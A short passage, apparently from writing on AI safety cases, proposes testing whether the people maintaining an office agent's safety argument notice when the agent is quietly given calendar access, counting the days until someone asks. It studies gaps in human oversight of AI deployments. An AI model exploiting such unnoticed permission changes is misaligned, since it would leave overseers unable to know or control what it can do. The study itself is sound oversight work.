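A company could try Dykstra's test cheaply by giving a copy of the office agent access to a calendar of invented appointments, without telling the people responsible for the safety argument. It would then record how many days pass before somebody asks whether the argument covers calendar access.
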